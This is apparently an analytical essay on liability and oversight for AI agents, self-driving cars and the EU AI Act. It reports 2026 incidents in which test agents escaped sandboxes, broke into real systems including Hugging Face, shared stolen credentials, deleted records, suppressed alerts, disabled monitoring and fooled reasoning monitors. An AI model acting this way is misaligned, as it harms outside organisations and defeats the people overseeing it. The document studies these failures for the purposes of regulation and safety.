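But containment failures can't be the whole explanation. At OpenAI, the agents got out of a tested sandbox by combining unknown flaws, not because someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too. Many useful agents need internet access, so they have to behave acceptably when they have it.

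Better-behaved models aren't enough by themselves either. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may exaggerate the danger. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its ordinary ChatGPT product can make a model more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and it had taken only one agent to find the exposed Hugging Face credentials and share them with the rest.

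Runtime review might have caught what the isolation and the models themselves failed to prevent, but reviewers can make the same mistake as the agent. Anthropic tested several reviewers on the three incidents it had studied closely. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep the agent's explanations from the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, though that classifier would have blocked only two of the three incidents.

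### A test is already an agent at work

Testing normally counts as a pre-deployment control. The 2026 incidents complicate this because an agent under test already takes actions with tools, and it can do real damage if it can reach a real system. OpenAI was still testing, but this did not protect Hugging Face.

Controls that begin at release also do not cover models that are never released. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that carried out most of the attack, so the model would not have later received the safeguards designed for customers.

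So a test needs its own decisions beforehand and oversight while it runs. Someone has to define which systems are in scope, check that the network matches the instructions, and name a person who can stop the run. The agent also needs an acceptable way to give up. Opus 4.6 couldn't abandon its task, and OpenAI's agents were given tasks they couldn't solve honestly, so the design of both tests left the agents no legitimate way to finish.

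Testers usually remove safeguards to see everything a model can do, but that reason applies only to some safeguards. A classifier that blocks attacks would hide the model's abilities, whereas a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and alerts a person has much less effect on the score unless the person stops the run. OpenAI still needs to test models without blocking their attacks, but it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training.

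However, monitoring has to withstand interference from the agents being monitored, because a person is unlikely to stop a run if the alert never arrives. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### California's case against OpenAI

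On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. One of the suit's two main claims is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people.

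Bonta argues that people at OpenAI could have foreseen the attack because of choices they made before it. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports further allegations that OpenAI deliberately removes protections while it trains and experiments, and that it ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack.

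Some of these allegations support foreseeability better than others. OpenAI knew that models cheat on tests and behave unpredictably, but every developer knows that, and it doesn't follow that any of them should have expected an attack on Hugging Face. The warnings in May, June and early July were much more specific, involving the same package service, the same kind of message board and, from late June, the same test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals should have triggered an earlier response, but Bonta has to show that a careful company would have responded to them at the time.

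He also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and OpenAI's cooperation with Bonta's office. The objection to being singled out is partly reasonable as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. It is weaker as a defence because a problem known throughout the industry is easier to foresee, although Anthropic and Meta disclosed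 their incidents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

Bonta wants court orders that would change how OpenAI works, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The penalty would be $200,000 per defendant if the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements by the number of people who saw them. Unless the court uses a count like that, the orders and the surrender of profits would matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

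### "The AI did it" as a defence

OpenAI has described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Under AB 316, a California law in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 bars a defendant from using Matthias's responsibility gap as an excuse, but it doesn't make a developer automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and the defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or say that someone else shares the fault. If the company whose records Claude deleted sued Anthropic in California, Anthropic couldn't argue in its defense that Claude chose the target on its own. It could argue that the partner who built the exercise was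 partly to blame for the open connection, and the company could reply that Anthropic should have checked the connection before starting the run.

AB 316's importance to Bonta's suit is less clear. The law refers to harm to the plaintiff, which fits a company suing over its own losses better than a state suing on behalf of the public. Bonta's theory also depends more on the choices of the people who set up, watched and restarted the tests than on the agents' choices.

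The court has yet to decide whether risky testing inside a company can be a public nuisance, whether OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, and how to count violations. Foreseeability may depend largely on whether the court finds that OpenAI knew, when it restarted the tests on 7 July, what one team had seen in May and what on-call staff had found in June. Whether European law covers risky internal testing is a separate dispute.

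## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

The European Union's AI Act works mostly before harm happens, by giving duties to two parties. The provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer uses the system under its own authority. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is both provider and deployer.

Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, and people's safety depends on them. Others are high-risk because their intended purpose falls within one of eight areas listed in Annex III, including education, employment and law enforcement. The Act has no separate category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that lawmakers deliberately left technical architecture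 out of the definition of an AI system. An agent therefore counts as an AI system, and its legal treatment depends on what it does and whom it affects.

The high-risk duties have not started yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and many of the national authorities weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. So there are no cases yet in which this division of duties has worked or failed, and the disagreements are about what the text requires.

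### Which hiring agents are high-risk

A supermarket chain might buy an agent that reads each job applicant's CV, scores it against the job's requirements, answers applicants' questions by chat, schedules interviews and sends rejections. Nannini and colleagues describe a typical recruitment agent in almost the same way and classify it as high-risk under the employment heading of Annex III.

Simpler hiring tools may not count as high-risk. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May. A tool that writes a job description from qualifications chosen by a person can be exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is high-risk. A tool that checks job adverts for discriminatory wording is not high-risk. A tool that points a recruiter to relevant data can count as merely preparatory, but one that makes a specific recommendation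 about an applicant can't.

The supermarket can't avoid the high-risk classification by having a recruiter approve each decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The vendor can't avoid it by dividing the work among several small agents either, since the guidelines assess linked agents as a single system. The rule on human involvement seems right, because people in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. If clicking "approve" were enough for an exemption, companies would have a reason to add approval steps that nobody takes seriously.

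Since 2 August 2026, providers of new systems have had to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI. This duty applies to the chat whatever the agent's risk class. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's final guidelines, agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act.

### What the vendor does before the sale

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the life of the system. For example, the provider might discover that its hiring agent gives low scores to people with gaps in their CVs, which would hurt parents who took time off, and change the scoring. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) object that this leaves out harms that emerge from an agent's interactions with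 the world and that its provider did not foresee.

Under Article 14, the provider must design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to halt the agent safely with a stop button or something similar.

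Under Article 14(3), the vendor can build an oversight measure into the agent or specify one for the deployer to carry out (European Commission, *Article 14*). For example, the vendor could make the agent hold every rejection email for 24 hours, and the instructions could require the supermarket to have a recruiter read a sample of the rejections during the delay.

The provider next establishes, through a conformity assessment, that the system meets the Act's requirements. Of the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor. The vendor of a recruitment agent may therefore assess its own product, even though the European Union has added "Agentic AI" to the list of technologies that assessors can apply to examine. The vendor then signs a declaration, registers the agent in an EU database and writes the instructions for use, which must describe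 the oversight measures and any later changes the vendor has planned.

The vendor therefore makes most of the important pre-deployment decisions, including several that determine what the supermarket must do later. Yet it has never met the supermarket's applicants and may not have made the language model its agent runs on. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies that build on someone else's model depend on its maker for information about the model's weaknesses, and that the Act is vague about how much the maker must tell them. The Omnibus requires the vendor and the model's maker to agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the vendor will get.

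### What the supermarket does once the agent is working

The deployer's duties are in Article 26, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces from the consolidated text. The supermarket must take appropriate measures to use the agent according to the instructions, and it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the instructions when monitoring the agent and keep the agent's logs for at least six months. If the supermarket has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

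Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing information about how the agent performs in use, which is called post-market monitoring. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The duties of providers of Annex III systems begin three months after that deadline.

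A supermarket uses a vendor's AI agent to screen job applicants, and the agent wrongly rejects a woman for a store manager job because of a four-year gap when she was caring for her children. A recruiter has an hour to check 300 rejections, or 12 seconds for each, and misses the mistake. The recruiter can explain what she did, but the supermarket, as the deployer, has to explain why it gave her so little time, because Article 26 requires it to support the people it assigns to oversight. If the agent's summary said only "insufficient recent experience" and didn't mention the gap, the vendor, as the provider, has to explain the summary.

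Both companies may fail to notice that the agent is doing this to hundreds of parents. The recruiter sees one application at a time, and the vendor can compare results across its customers only if they send the data. The supermarket has to compare rejection rates for men and women each month if the instructions require it. Otherwise, Article 26 doesn't clearly require the comparison, and a company that never looks at its totals has little reason to suspect a problem. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that private employers, unlike many public bodies, don't have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system.

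The applicant can ask the supermarket to explain the agent's role in the decision. The Act creates a good deal of answerability, in the sense used earlier, and exposes both companies to fines. But it gives the applicant no right to compensation, so she would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination, to determine who pays her.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

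A supermarket could become the provider of a high-risk AI system without writing any code. Suppose its managers have a general office agent that prepares reports and answers email, and the vendor's documents clearly rule out using it for hiring. The personnel department gives it 2,000 applications and asks for the best 50. If this becomes the department's practice, the supermarket has probably changed the agent's purpose and become the provider. It would then need a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment for an agent it didn't build. It is less clear whether one manager who tries this once has changed the agent's purpose.

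The original vendor stops being the provider of that system, but it must normally help the new provider. The European Union specified in the Omnibus that the vendor must hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. A vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the supermarket takes on all the duties but has no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

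This gives vendors a strong reason to rule out high-risk uses in writing. The draft guidelines are meant to prevent exclusions that exist only on paper. If a vendor markets a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude hiring, the agent is high-risk from the start and the vendor is its provider. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the vendor's other material indicates that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

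If the vendor means the exclusion and communicates it clearly, it seems fair to shift responsibility to the supermarket, which chose to ignore it. But the supermarket takes on the legal duties without gaining much control over the agent's performance. It decided how to use the agent, while the vendor and the maker of the model still control most of what determines how well it ranks people. In practice, the exception will probably stop careful companies from using general agents for hiring at all, while careless ones may become providers without realising it.

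### Learning that the vendor planned for and drift that it didn't

Substantial modification is the other difficult route in Article 25. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment.

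Some AI systems keep learning and automatically adapt how they work. Under Recital 128, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, such changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and examined them in the conformity assessment.

This works well for a system that learns within a known range, such as software that adjusts a handful of settings. It is harder to apply to an agent that keeps notes on past work, gains new tools and runs on a model that its supplier replaces every few months. Four changes to the supermarket's agent show where the difficulty lies:

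| Change | Did the vendor plan for it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns which shifts are hard to fill and gives more weight to applicants who can work them, within limits that the vendor tested | Yes | No new assessment |
| The vendor switches to a newer language model, and the scores change | No | The vendor needs a new assessment if the change affects compliance |
| The supermarket lets the agent search applicants' social media | No | The supermarket may become the provider |
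| The agent stores recruiters' past choices and gradually comes to favour applicants from two schools | No | Unclear |

The fourth change, behavioural drift, seems to meet the definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23), because the vendor didn't foresee it and it may make the agent discriminatory. But Article 25 applies to a deployer that *makes* one. It is hard to say that anyone made this one, since the recruiters were only doing their jobs and the vendor only built an agent that remembers. So the law could require a new assessment without making the supermarket responsible for carrying it out.

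This resembles Matthias's lift, which changed its own settings after delivery. But unlike the lift's manufacturer, the vendor can't defend itself by saying that the agent changed later, because Article 72 requires it to watch for such changes after the sale. The vendor may not be able to detect them, however. If 200 employers use the agent and each copy learns from different recruiters, there are soon 200 versions, none of which behaves exactly like the one the vendor assessed.

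Drift is also difficult to tell from an agent's ordinary variation between runs. The vendor could have measured that variation before the sale, so it doesn't count as a modification. To show that the agent has changed, someone has to compare many results from before and after the suspected change.

Nannini and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that high-risk agents with untraceable behavioural drift cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. Their reasoning is persuasive if the drift really is untraceable. A vendor that can't establish what has changed can't show that the change was within the range it assessed, or that the agent still performs consistently, as Article 15 requires throughout the system's life.

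But a vendor can do a lot to make drift traceable. It can number each version of the model, tools and instructions, keep a copy of the agent's memory, and erase the memory when it causes trouble. It can also write 500 imaginary applications, have every customer's agent score them each month, and investigate when the scores change. The monthly test would reveal the preference for two schools even if nobody could explain how it arose. These measures mean that the agent learns less from its users or that the vendor has to check what it learns, which is reasonable for a system that decides who gets a job interview.

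Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a full list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This is good advice for deployers too, because employees may add tools to the agent after the purchase.

### Can people oversee an agent in the way Article 14 describes?

Gardhouse and colleagues make two criticisms of the Act's oversight rules. The first is that Article 14 depends on people being able to follow what a system is doing in real time and to halt it or reverse its actions. Agents may be too fast or too numerous for this, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which some actions don't have.

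If the recruitment agent can send 2,000 rejections in a minute, a stop button is useless to a recruiter who spots the error after five minutes. OpenAI's staff had a similar problem in July, when they could stop test runs but did not yet know which one to stop.

However, this depends partly on design. With the 24-hour delay, the recruiter can stop all 2,000 emails before any are sent. Article 14 already requires effective oversight, so it can be read as requiring such delays wherever an agent would otherwise act too fast for people to intervene. The criticism is stronger for agents that must act quickly to be useful, such as one that defends a network against attacks.

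Gardhouse and colleagues' second criticism is that the Act requires too little of deployers. Providers must design and describe oversight measures, but they argue that nothing clearly obliges deployers to put complex measures into practice. They read the monitoring duty in Article 26 as a duty to observe passively and suspend use if a risk appears. This worries them because the deployer chooses the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings, and may have the most control over what it does.

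This goes somewhat too far. Article 26(1) requires deployers to use the agent according to its instructions. If those instructions require a recruiter to review rejections before they go out, a supermarket that skips the review violates the article. Article 26(3) lets deployers decide how to organise their staff to implement the provider's oversight measures, which would make little sense if they didn't have to implement them.

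But the criticism is right that the deployer's duties are only as demanding as the provider's instructions. A vendor that wants to sell its agent has a reason to keep the instructions short, since customers don't want to hire three more recruiters to follow them. If the instructions are only to "ensure appropriate human review", the supermarket can comply by doing very little. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidelines on deployers' duties, and these could set a minimum.

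### Can instructions given in advance count as oversight?

Baum and colleagues accept that people can't follow every step an agent takes. They count careful instructions beforehand and inspection afterwards as part of oversight, so they don't conclude that Article 14 is unworkable.

They match this to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). A person who can compare the agent's record with her instructions can monitor it and detect anomalies. If the instructions include reasons, she can use them to interpret the agent's output. If she can revise the instructions, and automatic triggers return decisions to her, she can override or stop the agent. On this view, the provider has to build an agent that can follow such instructions and leave a readable record, and the deployer has to write the instructions and do the checking.

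The text gives this reading some support. Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, which for the supermarket includes the morning when a manager tells the agent how to fill a new vacancy. She could tell it not to count career gaps against applicants and to refer those with unusual careers to a recruiter. The Act also doesn't require a person to approve each hiring result. Lawmakers could have written such a rule, since Article 14(5) generally forbids deployers to act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people have confirmed it.

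Article 14(3) also supports Baum and colleagues' argument, since it requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The supermarket can reasonably let the agent schedule interviews unsupervised while holding back rejections for review. But the clause can also count against their argument, because it requires more oversight for an agent with more autonomy. A company therefore can't cite the agent's independence as a reason to oversee it less.

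Instructions also can't replace the stop button, which Article 14(4) lists separately. Baum and colleagues regard advance instructions and intervention as complementary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation sets another limit by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. Even excellent instructions might not make it lawful for the agent to reject applicants with no human involvement.

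Baum and colleagues also identify a problem with their proposal. The meaning of "substantial modification" is uncertain, so a deployer that writes detailed instructions might change the system enough to become its provider. If courts took that view, the Act would burden an employer that tells its agent to ignore career gaps with a provider's duties, but not one that switches the agent on and leaves it alone. The vendor can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what customers may specify, testing the agent across that range, and recording the range in the conformity assessment, so that instructions within it are foreseen.

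Baum and colleagues think the evidence suggests that present agents don't yet meet the conditions for this kind of oversight. They say that if such oversight is necessary and companies can't provide it, companies should postpone high-risk uses. Like Nannini and colleagues, they would therefore keep some agents out of hiring for now. The main difference is that Baum and colleagues also explain what would make these agents acceptable.

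### Agents that reach the market before the deadline

Many recruitment agents may be exempt from these duties for a while after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems that reached the market before the deadline only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus, one unit sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

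A vendor could therefore sell its first copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same agent for years. Under this wording, the exemption might also continue if the agent's behaviour drifts. An agent could come to favour two schools because of what it has stored in memory, which would change its behaviour but arguably not its design. The exemption probably matters less for agents than for a machine that stays the same for a decade, because vendors want to adopt better models. Replacing the model looks like a significant change in design, though the Omnibus doesn't say so.

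### The Commission's inquiries and the research exemption

The Act also divides enforcement. If the company that makes a language model also sells a recruitment agent built on it, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises that company, and a national authority supervises the supermarket that deploys the agent. If a separate vendor built the agent, national authorities normally supervise both the vendor and the supermarket. After a serious failure, one regulator may therefore examine how the provider designed the agent's oversight while another examines how the deployer carried it out.

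The Commission also enforces separate duties, already in force, for companies that make general-purpose models. Under Article 55, the makers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The voluntary code that explains these duties lists loss of control and cyberattacks among the risks that every such company must assess. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

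The first major cases under the AI Act may concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents got out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

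Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a system or model reaches the market. The Omnibus amended other parts of Article 2 but not this one. The exemption has a clear purpose, since developers could hardly comply with every rule for finished products while still finding out what a model does.

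The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much, even though the agents reached real systems. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic intended to run simulations, and an agent's escape from a simulation doesn't obviously turn it into a real-world trial, although it would be odd if a company could avoid regulation because its containment failed.

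The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires model makers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" would have little effect. The argument should be strongest for a model that was already on the market when the company tested it, since the exemption covers only earlier work. It is weakest for the research model that OpenAI never meant to release, because a company that never puts a model on the market may not count as its provider.

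The timing could also matter, because the attack took place in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for breaking them. Even if the lawyers are right about the exemption, it exempts the tests only from the AI Act. Article 2(8) still requires exempt testing to comply with other EU law, and breaking into someone else's computers can be a crime under national law whatever the purpose of the test.

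## Moving responsibility away from the person at the wheel: self-driving cars

The question of who is responsible when a test harms an outsider arose for developers of self-driving cars long before it arose for developers of AI agents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driven by the company's software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

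### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
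| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looks down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent, then holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Watches the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when Vasquez takes over | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she would walk into the car's path.

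Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that the phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

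### What Uber had decided earlier

Uber's engineers added the one-second wait because they worried that the car would brake violently for things that weren't there. After the wait, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. Uber relied on the driver to deal with such emergencies, yet the software didn't alert her when the wait began. An alert at that point would probably have come too late for her to stop, but she might have hit Herzberg at a lower speed.

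Uber's modified Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse. But the conflict between the systems was solvable, since Uber changed its radar frequency after the crash and left Volvo's braking on.

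Uber had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Previously, one had watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking easier, and using a single operator let Uber put more cars on the road. A camera filmed the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones in the eleven months to February 2018. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

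The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's drug impairment and where she crossed, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state didn't require a company to apply for permission or submit a safety plan if a person was in the car.

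The NTSB also describes Vasquez's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to a system that rarely fails. This tendency is closely related to automation bias. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving.

### How prosecutors treated Uber and Vasquez

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office didn't explain why. Fortune (2019) reports that she sent Vasquez's case back to the police for more investigation and that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

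Polk's decision came eight months before the NTSB finished its report, though investigators had already disclosed that automatic braking was disabled. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports.

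So Uber settled with the family and had to explain its decisions to federal investigators, but only Vasquez got a criminal conviction.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that a human operator can shield an automated system from blame, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who had only limited control over it, and the technology and the organisation behind it keep their reputation. The paper is about how the public and the press see responsibility, not who is legally liable.

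One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks. Elish also gives a case where the blame didn't fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered none. Investigators had spent months on the causes and traced the fault to the manufacturer before the public heard about it.

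The Tempe crash followed the faster pattern. Within days, television stations were repeating the video of Vasquez looking down, and the city's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault". Investigators had not yet published anything about the braking.

But Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Nothing blocked her view of Herzberg, and she could have braked or steered at any time. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone. Watching the road for hours when nothing happens is hard, but her inattention was more than a brief lapse by a conscientious driver. She deserves some of the blame, and any theory that implies she was merely a scapegoat is wrong.

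Elish's account better describes what happened to Uber's share of the responsibility. She warns that blaming operators can hide other people who had as much control or more. Vasquez had a few seconds to prevent the death, while Uber had months and could have done so by leaving Volvo's braking on, keeping a second person in the car or checking the videos. Uber couldn't know which of its 254 drivers in Tempe would stop watching, but it had already caught enough of them with phones to know that some would. Polk may still have been right that none of this was a crime, since a bad safety programme isn't necessarily criminal, but nobody can tell without knowing her reasons.

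### A law that starts from the opposite end

In Tempe, the law treated the person in the driver's seat as the driver although software was driving. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach for cars that pass a test beforehand. To pass, a car must be able to travel "autonomously", safely and legally. It isn't travelling autonomously if a person is monitoring it or its surroundings so they can intervene immediately. A car that needs someone like Vasquez to monitor it therefore fails the test, however good its software is.

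The minister responsible, the Secretary of State, decides whether a car passes. The authorisation specifies which feature does the driving, how it switches on and off, and where and in what conditions it may be used, for example only on motorways in dry weather. It also states whether the feature needs a person in the car who can take over.

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company generally responsible for making sure the car keeps passing the test. The company must be competent, reputable and financially sound, and its name goes in a public register. If a car commits a traffic infraction, the minister can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The minister can also suspend it on suspicion while investigating.

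While the feature is driving, a person who could take over is called the user-in-charge. Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives. The immunity doesn't cover the user's own condition or qualifications, so she can still be prosecuted for being drunk or unlicensed. She also commits an offence if she switches the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state.

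When the car needs the person at the wheel to take over, it issues a transition demand. The minister must set requirements so that any legal user, including one with a disability, can perceive the demand and has enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, give another signal when the time is up, and handle a lack of response safely. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the person must have.

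### One journey from Leeds to Sheffield

Suppose that in a few years a nurse drives home from Leeds to Sheffield in a car authorised to drive itself on motorways in dry weather.

| Moment | Who answers for the driving? |
|---|---|
| She drives through Leeds to the motorway | She does |
| She switches the feature on and stops watching the road | The self-driving entity |
| The car cuts in front of a motorcyclist | The self-driving entity |
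| Rain starts, and the car issues a transition demand | The self-driving entity, until the time runs out |
| She takes the wheel before the time runs out | She does, from then on |
| Or she ignores the demand and the time runs out | She does, unless the car then fails to cope safely |

If the motorcyclist falls, the police can't prosecute the nurse for careless driving. The company is responsible for whether the car is fit to drive itself, so it isn't automatically prosecuted in her place. It may have to explain the manoeuvre to the minister and could lose its authorisation. Her immunity covers criminal offences, so it doesn't determine who compensates the motorcyclist.

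The change of control could easily have made drivers responsible for danger the car had already created. Suppose the car hands over when it is already much too close to a lorry, and the nurse hits the lorry a second later. The Act protects her if the collision results from what the car did earlier and she has driven as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

Ignoring the demand is riskier for her. If the car then stops on the motorway, as its designers intended, and blocks a lane, she may be held responsible. If it instead swerves across two lanes, she keeps her immunity for what happens, because the car has failed to cope safely.

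The nurse must prove that the feature was driving and that her time hadn't run out. Most of the evidence will be in the car's recorded data, which the company may control. The Act allows the minister to make companies collect and share such data, and the nurse will need those rules to be good. Vasquez's story about the tablet shows how much the data can matter, although it counted against her.

The transition period also needs to be realistic. Elish points out that an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even though people are bad at stepping into an emergency at the last minute. If ministers chose too short a period for someone who hasn't looked at the road for half an hour, the user-in-charge would become a moral crumple zone as soon as the period ended. The requirement that the car cope without her is the best protection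 against this, because safety then doesn't depend on her responding in time.

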